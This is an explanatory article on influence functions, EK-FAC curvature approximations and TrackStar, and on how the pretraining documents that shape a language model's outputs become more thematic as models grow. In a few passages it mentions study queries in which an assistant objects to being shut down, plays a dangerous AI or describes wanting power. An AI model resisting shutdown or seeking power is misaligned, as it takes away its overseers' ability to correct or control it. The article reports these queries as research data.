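# How the pretraining documents behind a language model's outputs become more abstract as models grow

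## What an influence score measures

Training data attribution is the study of which training documents led a language model to produce a particular output. The model's parameters are little direct help because training blends the effects of a vast number of documents into them. Influence functions, a statistical method from the 1970s, estimate each document's effect as a score, which is positive if the document made the output more probable and negative if it made the output less probable. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the top-scoring documents mostly share words with the output when the model is small, and a theme when it is large. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) later found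 that, for simple mathematics, the top documents often show how to reach an answer but seldom contain it.

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters in small steps so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the text of an enormous corpus. Post-training covers all later training, such as fine-tuning on sample conversations and reinforcement learning, and turns the text predictor into something like a chat assistant. The documents in both studies come from pretraining. Each document is a stretch of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words of English, which has a single score and may be only part of an article or chapter.

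A query is a prompt plus the completion whose probability researchers want to explain. In one query that Ruis and colleagues used, the prompt is a request to calculate (7 - 4) * 7 step by step, and the completion is the model's worked solution, ending in 21. The probability of a completion is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is often tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat makes the probability about 2.72 times as high.

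### From a counterfactual to a formula

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a plain-language summary of work by Grosse and colleagues, frames influence as a counterfactual question about how the trained parameters, and therefore the outputs, would change if one more copy of a training example were added to the dataset. Measuring this directly means retraining the model once for every document of interest, which is impractical for a large model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought a shortcut from statistics to deep learning. It estimates the change without retraining, and deriving it takes only a few lines of calculus.

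Write θ for the model's parameters, N for the number of training documents and L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z. For a language model the loss is minus the log-probability of the document's tokens. Training, in its idealised form, finds the θ with the lowest average loss, R(θ). Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The response function gives the parameters that training would have ended with if the training example z had been given extra weight ε. At ε = 0, these are the actual model's parameters. Setting ε = 1/N corresponds to adding one copy of z, and ε = −1/N to removing one. Computing the whole function is infeasible, but its slope at ε = 0 can be computed without retraining and gives a first estimate of how these changes would affect the parameters.

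At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term becomes H · dθ*/dε, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ*). What permits the step is the implicit function theorem: if H has an inverse, the equation really does define θ* as a smooth function of ε near zero. Solving for the slope gives

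dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

That is a shift in parameters, a vector with as many entries as the model has weights, and no one can read it. So choose a quantity of interest f(θ), in this case the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt, and apply the chain rule:

score(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying the score by ε gives the estimated change in f. Grosse and colleagues take f to be a log-probability, so a positive score means the document makes the completion more likely. Koh and Liang take f to be the loss on a test example, which reverses the sign.

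The gradient ∇f points in the direction in parameter space that raises the completion's log-probability fastest, and −∇L(z) points in the direction a plain training step on the document would move the parameters. If H were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of these two vectors, and a document would score high when training on it also made the completion more likely. The score also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a simple classifier, examples with a high loss have more influence.

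H accounts for the rest of the corpus. Koh and Liang describe its role as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the average loss is steeply curved, a small change in the parameters would worsen the predictions on many other documents, so one extra copy of z shifts the parameters only slightly. Where the loss is nearly flat, there is little resistance, and the same extra copy shifts them much further.

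### Models that never reach a minimum

The derivation assumes that there is one best θ and that training has found it. Both assumptions fail for large networks. A network with more parameters than the data can determine has many equally good minima. The loss is then flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, and the minimum that training reaches depends on where it started. Developers also stop training before it converges, to save money and to avoid overfitting. At that point the gradient is not zero, H may have negative eigenvalues (directions in which the loss curves downwards), and the formula has no obvious meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the original form performs poorly in practice. When H had negative eigenvalues, Koh and Liang added a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping.

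Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula estimates. They split the difference between its results and those of real retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the finished weights. The second comes from damping, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The third comes from stopping training early, because when a half-trained model is retrained without one example, much of the change comes from the extra training. Bae and colleagues do not count these three as errors, since they reflect a difference in what is being estimated. The other two are errors, one from approximating a curve by its tangent and one from solving the equations only approximately. In most networks, they were at least ten times smaller than the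 first three.

So the formula is a decent estimate of something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues define that something as the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ stands for the weights at which training stopped, and h(θ, xᵢ) for the network's outputs on training input xᵢ. D, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. It is the loss at the new outputs minus the loss predicted by a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs. It is zero if the outputs haven't changed, and never negative because the usual losses are convex in the outputs. For the loss that language models use, this is equivalent to replacing the true labels with the model's own predictions at θˢ, which makes θˢ an optimum by construction, however early training stopped.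 The middle term is the extra weight on the document, as before. The last term penalises distance from the old weights, and λ, first introduced as a numerical patch, sets the strength of that penalty.

Running the same implicit differentiation on this objective yields the score that studies of large models use:

score(z) = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average of Jᵀ H_out J over the training data, where J is the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and H_out is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is what the Hessian of the loss with respect to the parameters would be if the network were linear around its current weights. It has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive λ to its diagonal makes it invertible.

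This kind of influence score describes a small adjustment to the finished model, with its other predictions held roughly in place, rather than the result of retraining the model without the document. Grosse and colleagues expect such scores to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations. Only experiments can show how well the scores predict the results of actual retraining.

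### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second, so H = diag(4, 0.25). The query gradient is ∇f = (1, 1), so raising either parameter helps the completion equally. Document A has the loss gradient (−2, 0) and document B has (0, −0.5). Training on A therefore raises the first parameter a lot, while training on B raises the second a little.

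| Calculation | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product (H replaced by the identity) | 2 | 0.5 |
| With the curvature H | 0.5 | 2 |
| With damping, λ = 0.25 | about 0.47 | 1 |

The plain dot product ranks A first by a factor of four, but dividing each push by the curvature in its direction reverses the order. A's push of 2 is divided by a curvature of 4, so it moves the first parameter by 0.5 per unit of ε. B's push of 0.5 is divided by a curvature of 0.25, so it moves the second parameter by 2. Damping reduces B's lead because it adds 0.25 to both curvatures, which raises the first only from 4 to 4.25 but doubles the second to 0.5.

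B's lead disappears at λ = 1, where both documents score 0.4, and A leads again at larger values, as it did with the plain dot product. The ranking therefore depends partly on a constant that the researcher picks. Grosse and colleagues set λ for each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. In this toy model, their rule would give a λ of about 0.21 and leave B ahead.

The example also suggests why the correction might affect which kind of document ranks highest. Changing the model in directions tied to very common features of text, such as frequent words or formatting, would plausibly raise the loss on many documents, whereas a rarer subject may have a flatter direction that it shares with little else. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses the damped score to weight data for steering a model's internal activations, describes the correction in similar terms, as favouring influence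 specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

### EK-FAC: curvature for billions of parameters

A diagonal matrix with two entries is easy to invert, but the curvature matrix for one network layer with M inputs and P outputs has (MP)² entries. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. Earlier work avoided forming the matrix and used an iterative solver to approximate the product of its inverse and a vector. The solver often took thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and had to run again for every query.

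Grosse and colleagues used an approximation from 2018 instead, eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It begins by treating the layers of the network as independent, which breaks G into one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights at a single token is the product of two vectors, the activations coming in and the gradient arriving at the layer's outputs. If the two vary independently of each other, the whole block collapses into a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one with the second moments of the activations (A) and one with those of the output gradients (S). A Kronecker product, with the sign ⊗, multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. That much is plain K-FAC. The eigenvectors of A and S supply a set of directions for the layer, and EK-FAC keeps these directions but discards the strengths that the product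 implies. It measures directly how much the gradients vary along each direction:

G(layer) ≈ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S) Λ (Q_A ⊗ Q_S)ᵀ

Q_A and Q_S hold the eigenvectors, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the measured strengths. Inverting is now as easy as in the two-parameter example. We rotate into these directions, divide by each strength plus λ, and rotate back. Describing the layer's curvature now takes three million numbers instead of a trillion, which is still three times the number of weights in the layer. For the two models that Ruis and colleagues studied, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the curvature estimates came to over 300 billion numbers.

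To compute A, S and Λ, the procedure feeds the model real text, samples the next tokens from the model's own predictions, and computes gradients as if those samples were the right answers. It uses these gradients instead of the ones from training because they yield G rather than a cruder version of it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that repeated EK-FAC runs with the same settings sometimes gave different results, and names the sampled answers as the probable cause.

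Both large studies also cover only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They leave out the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, so the scores exclude any influence that runs through those weights. EK-FAC can be applied to attention heads too, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this by treating the query and key weights of a head as one block because their updates are strongly correlated. Ruis and colleagues took the curvature and the document gradients from the base models but the query gradients from fine-tuned versions, and they further assumed that the curvature of the fine-tuning phase was the identity matrix.

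The eigenvalue correction may be the least important part of EK-FAC. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically on GPT-2-type language models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. EK-FAC is still used, for instance in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which adopts it as a practical compromise between computation and accuracy.

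### The cost of scanning documents

With EK-FAC, the main bottleneck becomes computing the document gradients. For each query, one computes (G + λI)⁻¹∇f once and then takes its dot product with the gradient of every candidate document. Each document gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, as a training step does, so covering the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. A naive implementation would repeat that computation for every new query.

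One way to reduce computation is to score fewer documents. Grosse and colleagues tried filtering them with TF-IDF, a method from information retrieval that rates a document by the tokens it shares with the query and gives rare tokens more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches per query and computed influence scores only for those. This filter takes little compute, but it is poorly suited to studying abstract influence because, as Grosse and colleagues point out, it will miss documents that influence an output without sharing its words.

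Query batching avoids the need for the filter by using one pass over the documents to score many queries. This works because a document's gradient does not depend on the query, but all the query vectors must fit in memory. Each vector is about as large as the part of the model under study, so Grosse and colleagues compressed them, storing each layer's matrix as a product of two thin ones (a rank-32 approximation). This barely changed the scores on the 52-billion-parameter model and let hundreds of queries share a pass. They estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered documents would contain ten that score at least as high as the ten best found with the filter. For most of their analyses, they scanned at least 10 million.

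Sindlinger and colleagues found that batching with the same rank of 32 agreed only loosely with two other ways of applying the curvature (rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.75), which is some reason for caution about the compression. They used 16 pairs of queries per grammatical phenomenon, which they call a small set, and scored the difference between two nearly identical sentences. Small errors have a large effect on such a difference, so the scores for an ordinary query are probably less fragile than these correlations suggest.

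Even with batching, scoring takes a lot of computation. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 100 queries on each of their two models. In a web post about the study, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues put the total at a billion dot products between gradients. The documents were still only a sample of the pretraining data. In this literature, "top-influence documents" always means the highest-scoring documents among those scanned, and a more influential one may well be in the unsearched part of the corpus.

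### How to read a published score

The formula gives the change in log-probability per unit of ε, and adding one copy of a document corresponds to an ε of only 1/N. If the toy model above had a corpus of 1,000 documents, B's damped score of 1 would mean that another copy of B adds a thousandth of a nat. Published scores are on a more convenient scale. For Grosse and colleagues, a score of 1 means that one added copy raises the log-probability of the whole completion by one nat, which multiplies its probability by about 2.72. A score of 0.1 corresponds to multiplying it by about 1.11.

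Ruis and colleagues start from the same scale, then divide by the information content of the completion, which is minus its log-probability. If a completion has an information content of 20 nats and a document raises its log-probability by 0.1, the score is 0.005. This makes short and long completions comparable, but the scores must be converted before they can be compared with those of Grosse and colleagues. Sindlinger and colleagues rescale every gradient to the same length, so their scores are cosine similarities between −1 and 1. These scores are good for ranking documents but can't be interpreted in nats.

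A score in nats also applies to only one copy of a document. Adding up the scores of many documents estimates their combined effect only if the response is close to linear, and Bae and colleagues found that the error from this assumption grew sharply as they removed more examples at once.

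## How influential documents changed from 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues compared four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and reported that influential documents become more abstract as models grow. Anthropic described this as perhaps the most striking trend in the results. The researchers read the highest-scoring documents for each model, mostly from scans without the TF-IDF filter.

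All four models had the same queries, so their lists of influential documents are comparable. Many queries came from conversations with an experimental AI assistant, a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four, so the completion is often the assistant's answer rather than the studied model's own output. This puts the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, at a disadvantage. It would probably seldom produce a correct solution to a word problem or a sustained political joke, so its top documents are the ones that help most with text it may barely be able to predict.

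### Shared words and shared themes

A document has lexical overlap with a query if the two share words or short strings, even if these mean different things in each. It has a thematic relation to the query if they share a subject, situation or genre but few words. The query that Grosse and colleagues call "trade" illustrates both. A user tells the assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the helpfulness module proposes a deal: a very helpful but slightly harmful answer now, in return for a very harmless but slightly unhelpful one next time. The assistant refuses because such deals encourage "a race to the bottom". For the smallest model, the displayed document is an opinion piece about parody and misinformation that contains the phrase "race to the bottom". For the largest, it is a passage on designing objectives for AI agents, in which a cleaning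 robot damages the floor while trying out a wire brush. The passage doesn't involve modules or a deal, but it is about the same problem of getting useful behaviour from an AI system without harm.

The contrast is sharper for a query that invites a joke. The user claims to have a condition that makes true statements read as false, asks for false information as a remedy, and then asks who the prime minister of Canada is. The assistant names Justin Bieber and says he has made Nickelback the official government band and replaced hockey with ball-in-a-cup. All of the smallest model's top 50 documents contain keywords from the query, such as the band's name, but have no deeper connection to it. The example shown is a post by someone who remixed a Nickelback song. The largest model's top 50 contain political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures or cartoon characters. The example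 shown is a spoof of Brexit in which parts of a Scottish island split up and one of them negotiates a deal with North Korea to swap peat for kimchi.

Mathematics and code follow the same pattern. In one word problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the completion works out the total of 72. The document displayed for the smallest model comes from a court case about the clips that should have held up an elevator car. The one for the largest model calculates, step by step, the average number of friends in a group of four girls. Shared wording and shared reasoning are still hard to separate here, because the word "friends" is in both the problem and the largest model's document.

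The programming query is a Python implementation of binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. Grosse and colleagues replaced its informative names with single letters, removing most of the surface clues to what the code does. The document displayed for the smallest model repeats the letters A, B and C, while one of the top documents for the largest model implements binary search in Java, with ordinary names.

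| Query | Displayed document, 810 million parameters | Displayed document, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A deal between two AI modules | 0.681: opinion piece with the phrase "race to the bottom" | 0.126: designing an AI agent's objectives |
| Justin Bieber as prime minister | 2.570: post about a Nickelback song | 0.096: satire on Brexit |
| Clips sold to friends | 0.411: court case about elevator clips | 0.081: worked calculation of an average |
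| Binary search with single-letter names | 0.149: repeated letters A, B and C | 0.015: binary search in Java |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.122: economics text that gives the answer | 0.055: study questions that give the answer |

The larger model's scores are lower in every row. A score reflects the size of a document's effect, not how the document is related to the model's output, so the lower scores are not evidence of abstraction.

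The displayed document is not always the highest-scoring one. By default, Grosse and colleagues show the top document that passes a filter against influence concentrated in a few tokens. For the clips problem, they skipped five documents on the smallest model that only repeat tokens such as "add", and they show the second-ranked document for the largest model. The first was a spoken walk-through of a trigonometry problem, which is also mathematics but doesn't mention friends. The Brexit satire is one example from the top 50. The Java code ranked third after filtering, and the researchers chose it because they found it interesting. A Python program with if-else statements and a Java implementation of quicksort, a different algorithm, ranked above it. Both are much less closely related to the query than the displayed code. The smallest model's top 100 for this query also contain real code,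 though less of it involves searching a list.

### Facts and quotations

The last row of the table is an exception to the trend. Its query is the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index", and the displayed documents for both models state that this index is the most common measure. Grosse and colleagues report that for simple factual queries, the top 100 documents often contain the needed information at every model size.

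The same is true of famous quotations. For six queries that begin a well-known passage, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina* or the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 documents all contained nearly the same passage for every model the researchers examined. When a completion is a fixed name or sentence, documents that contain it obviously help predict it, so documents that lack it are unlikely to outrank them, even for a larger model. The shift towards themes therefore appears mainly in longer answers with many possible wordings.

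### English documents and translated queries

Translating queries can test for lexical overlap without asking a reader to judge themes. Grosse and colleagues used two English queries, one in which the assistant objects to being shut down and one that completes "Water is composed of" with "hydrogen and oxygen". For each model, they took the ten English documents that scored highest on each query. They then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish by hand and scored the same documents against the translations.

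On the smallest model, the English documents had almost no influence on the translated queries. The cross-lingual influence grew gradually with model size and was strongest at 52 billion parameters. Translation removes nearly every shared word, so a document that scored highly because it contained "continue existing" no longer shares that phrase with the query. An English document that keeps some of its influence on a Korean query must be related to it by more than wording.

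An English document that states what water consists of shares both the fact and the words with the English water query, so its high score could come from either. The Korean translation of the query shares only the fact with that document. In the larger models, English text about the composition of water also raises the probability of the Korean sentence, so the influence of factual documents appears to depend less on wording as models grow, even though the documents still contain the answer.

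The test used only ten documents for each of two queries, and Grosse and colleagues present the results as shaded grids without giving the scores. Another possible explanation is that the smallest model was poor at Korean and Turkish, so even an English document with a closely related theme could have little influence on the translated completion. The models would still differ in how they generalise, but the difference would have more to do with their command of languages than their use of themes.

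### Which layers produce the abstract matches

EK-FAC treats the layers of a network as independent, so an influence score is a sum of one term per layer. Grosse and colleagues used this to measure how much each part of the largest model contributes to influence. They divided its layers into nine blocks and averaged each block's scores over the top 500 documents for each of 50 queries. The influence was spread almost evenly from the bottom of the network to the top.

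Individual queries differ considerably from this average. For famous quotations and simple facts, most of the influence comes from the upper layers, which are closest to the predicted tokens. For word problems, code and translation, it comes mainly from the middle layers. When the assistant plays a dangerous AI, the influence also comes mostly from the middle layers, with some from both ends. The smallest model shows a roughly similar but less consistent pattern, and no clear pattern for mathematics and coding queries. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this is because it generalises less well in those subjects.

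They also re-ranked the 10,000 highest-scoring documents from the full scan using only the lower, middle or upper third of the largest model's layers. For the inflation query, the top document for the lower third is a report on the American Consumer Price Index for July 2018. The top document for the middle third covers other economic indicators, including consumer confidence, the trade deficit and personal spending, but never mentions the Consumer Price Index. The top document for the upper third is about retail inflation and the Consumer Price Index in India.

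So a single model can match the same query to documents at different levels of abstraction, depending on the layer. The lower layers work on tokens the model has just read and the upper layers on tokens it is about to predict, which would explain why matches in those layers stay close to the wording. This explanation also fits the exception for facts, since queries such as the one about inflation draw mainly on the upper layers. Many earlier studies saved computation by scoring documents on the last layer alone, which, on this evidence, would hide much of the thematic influence that Grosse and colleagues found.

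The researchers show the top documents from this test for only two queries, the one about inflation and one in which the assistant describes wanting power. The test also re-ranked only documents that had already scored highly with all layers included, so it would have missed any document with a strong middle-layer match that the other layers cancelled out.

### How crowdworkers described the documents

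Grosse and colleagues also had workers recruited through the company Surge AI summarise the top six documents for each of seven queries on three of the models (810 million, 6.4 billion and 52 billion parameters), a total of 126 query-document pairs. The workers described the relation between the two texts in about a sentence and could say that there was none. They saw only the pairs and brief instructions, so they had no reason to favour one model size over another.

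The instructions encouraged workers to look for connections, telling them that experiments suggested the excerpts may have influenced a chatbot and that some links might be subtle. One worker connected an article about photography to a query about a bullet because photographers take "shots". Grosse and colleagues conclude that the workers found most of the documents relevant. They don't break this down by model size, but the individual descriptions allow a rough comparison.

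Relevance improved most clearly on a word problem about a babysitter, Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The smallest model's six most influential documents were a passage on German politics and five texts that were mostly or entirely code. Workers called five of the six irrelevant, and the best suggested link for the other was that its code contained many dollar signs. For the largest model, four of the top six contained math word problems. Relevance also improved for binary search, where the smallest model's list included texts about erectile dysfunction medication and life in Azerbaijan, while all six of the largest model's documents were code.

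For the query about a deal between modules, three of the largest model's six influential documents concerned AI and its risks or goals. Another was about emissions trading, which seems to match the query on the word "trade", and another was a story about a slug that believes it is a snail without a shell. Evidently, the influential documents at 52 billion parameters still include some word matches and some documents with no clear connection to the query.

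Other queries show no such improvement. One was about where a bullet fired into the sky would go without gravity or air resistance. All six of the smallest model's documents related to motion, forces or bullets, and the top one contained the question word for word. The largest model's documents were also mostly about physics, but they included the article on photography. For the query whose completion names George Washington as the first American president, four of the smallest model's documents mentioned Washington. According to the workers' descriptions, only two of the largest model's did. Its top document was about the television series *Doctor Who*, and the worker could link it to the query only through the word "first".

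The documents for the inflation query did change with model size, becoming closer matches. All six for the largest model mentioned the Consumer Price Index. The smallest model's six were mostly about inflation in general, and only one clearly gave the index as its measure. These six all scored above the document in the table, so a displayed example can differ considerably from the top of the unfiltered list. At 6.4 billion parameters, one document was about lava flows that inflate. For this query, the larger model's documents share more of the important words with the completion, so "more relevant" describes the change better than "more abstract".

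For the bullet and Washington queries, the 6.4-billion-parameter model's documents seem less relevant than the smallest model's. The bullet list included descriptions of rowing machines and an explanation of Bitcoin, and the Washington list covered early airlines and the history of MTV. The comparison is imperfect because the workers also received documents that the sparsity filter would have removed, and some of the strangest matches may be errors of the method. Still, the descriptions support a difference between the smallest and largest models on arithmetic, code and the query about AI modules, though not a steady change with model size on every query.

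### Sensitivity to the order of phrases

Even the largest model's influence patterns have a limit that is surprising if abstraction means grasping a fact regardless of its wording. Grosse and colleagues noticed that in the top documents for the Washington query, a phrase like "first President of the United States" repeatedly came before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they wrote short documents that were not in the training data and computed influence scores for them.

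The queries used invented facts so that the model would have to learn a new association. One query completes "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Rewordings of this statement stayed influential as long as they kept the meaning and put the name after the description. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and omitting the name reduced it to almost nothing.

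Putting the name before the description also sharply reduced influence. A document that begins with Zorald Pfaff and then says he was the first president of Astrobia keeps some influence, but its score is the same without the description, so the remaining influence seems to come from the name alone. Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern for an invented substance, gleem, made of hydrogenium and oxium, and report similar results for real people and substances.

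The effect extends to translation. For a query that translates a paragraph from English into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential documents place the English text before its Mandarin version. Grosse and colleagues reversed the order in these documents and report that the influence scores fell at least tenfold. In the example they print, the score falls less, from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scores 0.020, so about two thirds of the remaining influence could come from the mere presence of Mandarin. They found this sensitivity to order at every model size.

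*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* suggests a possible reason why reversing the order of a document's phrases reduces its influence. When a model predicts "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was", it represents the description in its lower layers and works out the name in its upper layers. In a document with the reverse order, the lower layers process the name and the upper layers predict the description. The layers don't share weights, so training on the reversed document mostly changes different parameters from the ones the query depends on. The influence score adds up the agreement between the document's and the query's gradients layer by layer, so it is small.

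This experiment measured influence scores and did not include a full training run, and Grosse and colleagues leave open that a model trained on a fact in one order could learn to use it in the other. By this measure, though, a document can influence a query written in another genre or language, yet lose nearly all its influence on a simple fact when two phrases swap places. Greater abstraction therefore seems to mean that a wider variety of preceding text can support a given continuation, which is less than being able to use a fact in either direction.

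### How the researchers judged abstraction

Grosse and colleagues did not measure abstraction numerically. They read highly ranked documents, described how these related to the queries, and printed examples. Some of their descriptions cover many documents, such as the top 50 for the Bieber query, but even these depend on what the reader considers a shared theme.

Themes are flexible, so a reader who expects abstraction can find a distant one in almost any document, while another reader may see the same document as irrelevant. For the query in which the assistant objects to being shut down, the largest model's ten most influential documents include a scene in which the computer Hal is sorry that the crew can't stay, and another document about a car dealer trying to recover the money for a truck. Some lexical overlap also persists, since one of the ten contains the phrase "continue existing",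 which appears throughout the smallest model's list.

The researchers do report one count of shared keywords, but it compares two methods on only the 810-million-parameter model. They ranked 100,000 documents for the inflation query with EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, and with the plain dot product of gradients, which does not. Among each method's top 50 documents, 36 from EK-FAC and 10 from the dot product contained "consumer price index", "measure" or "inflation". The dot product's top result was a glossary of vehicle damage. Even a small model's keyword matches therefore depend on the curvature correction. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, and one reason they give is that this correction is hard to approximate at scale.

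Grosse and colleagues could fairly easily have compared word overlap across model sizes, because they already had a suitable measure in TF-IDF. Applying it to each model's top 100 documents would show whether overlap falls as models grow, and on which queries. It could not show that the remaining relation is thematic, because irrelevant documents also share few words with a query. To show that, readers who did not know the model size would have to rate every document's relevance on a common scale.

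## Whether larger models draw on more abstract documents in every task

As models grew from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, the shift from shared words to shared themes appeared mainly in queries with long, loosely constrained answers. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of factual recall, using three models, 5,415 facts, and Wikipedia sentences as the candidate documents. As models improved, however, the sentences scored as most influential more often stated the fact itself.

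The three models had 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. All trained on C4, a public collection of English web text, and went through its 160 billion tokens twice in the same order, so differences in their influential documents can't come from different data. Each query pairs a prompt about a fact with the true answer, even when the model would have given another. A typical query has the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:" and the completion "USA". The facts cover up to 97 types of relation, such as country or native language, and the sample balances rare and common facts. From smallest to largest, the models completed 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% of such prompts correctly.

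### How TrackStar searches a whole corpus

The method, TrackStar, is a relative of the influence scores that Grosse and colleagues used, with changes that make a full search affordable. For any text z, whether document or query, it computes a vector

g(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

and scales it to length 1. A document's score for a query is the dot product of their two vectors, which is a cosine similarity and not a value in nats.

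V contains the optimiser's estimate of the typical squared gradient for each parameter. Dividing gradients by its square root stops parameters whose gradients are usually large from dominating the score. P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536. R corrects for curvature, as G does in the scores described earlier. Applying R's inverse square root to both the document and query vectors splits the correction between them.

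Because P is the same for every query, Chang and colleagues could compute each document's vector once and store it. The vectors for all 365 million C4 passages take up 87 terabytes. The researchers could then compare every query with the entire training set, so they didn't miss any higher-scoring documents. The gradients also cover the attention layers, which the two large EK-FAC studies left out.

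Unusually, R comes partly from the gradients of the queries. Queries about birthplaces all share a template, and a document that only helps the model predict that template would otherwise score well on all of them. R gives less weight to gradient components that many queries share, so these documents rank lower and documents tied to the particular fact rank higher.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that make it more probable

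An entailing document states or implies the fact that answers a query. It may not influence the model's prediction, and Chang and colleagues measured entailment and influence separately.

For entailment they used the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average across queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first entailing document. A method has an MRR of 1 if it always ranks an entailing document first, and 0.5 if the first entailing document is always ranked second.

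They measured influence with a test called tail-patching. They trained the finished model for one extra step on a single retrieved document, using the pretraining settings, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten documents for each query. Retraining without the documents would test their contribution more directly, but it would take too much compute for a model of this size.

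The researchers compared TrackStar with two methods that don't use the model being studied. BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Gecko is a separate neural network that represents texts as vectors, placing texts with similar meanings close together. They ran each method on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, using a database that marks which sentences entail each fact, and then on all of C4, where a language model judged entailment. In a manual check of 200 of that model's judgements, 13% of the positive ones and 11% of the negative ones were wrong.

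| Source of documents (8-billion-parameter model) | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences marked as entailing | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 is much better at finding documents that contain the fact. In C4, it placed an entailing passage in the top ten for 84.5% of facts, against 51.5% for TrackStar. But a training step on one of TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as a step on one of BM25's. On the Wikipedia sentences, those TrackStar selected had a larger effect than even the sentences marked as entailing the fact. This gap was wider when only the first document for each fact was counted (+1.90% against +0.89%), and rewording the prompts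 did not remove it.

Tail-patching favours TrackStar, which selects documents by their gradients, because a training step also moves the model along a gradient. The test measures which documents would affect the finished model, and these may not be the ones from which it learned the fact. When the model already gets a fact right, training on another statement of it has little room to improve the answer. The marked sentences raised the probability of the answer by 1.10% for facts the model got wrong, but by only 0.32% for facts it got right.

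### Larger models and entailing documents

TrackStar's MRR rose with both parameter count and the number of training tokens. Chang and colleagues think this suggests that more capable models rely more on examples that entail the fact. In this dataset, a sentence that entails a fact almost always names both of its entities, such as the college and the country. So on factual queries, the sentences that influence larger models probably share more of the query's important words, the opposite of what we would expect if larger models shifted from words to themes in every task.

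In the study by Grosse and colleagues, the documents for the inflation query changed in the same way, but one query is weak evidence, and the documents for the George Washington query changed in the opposite way. TrackStar's trend is based on thousands of facts and an explicit measure, so it should carry more weight for factual recall.

Still, the trend comes from Wikipedia sentences that the models didn't train on, so it describes how the models would respond to those sentences. There is no equivalent comparison across model sizes for C4. The trend also covers models only up to 8 billion parameters, well short of 52 billion. The compression to 65,536 numbers probably doesn't explain the trend. At that length, results had begun to level off for the two smaller models but were still improving for the largest, so a longer vector would more likely widen the difference than close it.

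### Influential documents that do not state the fact

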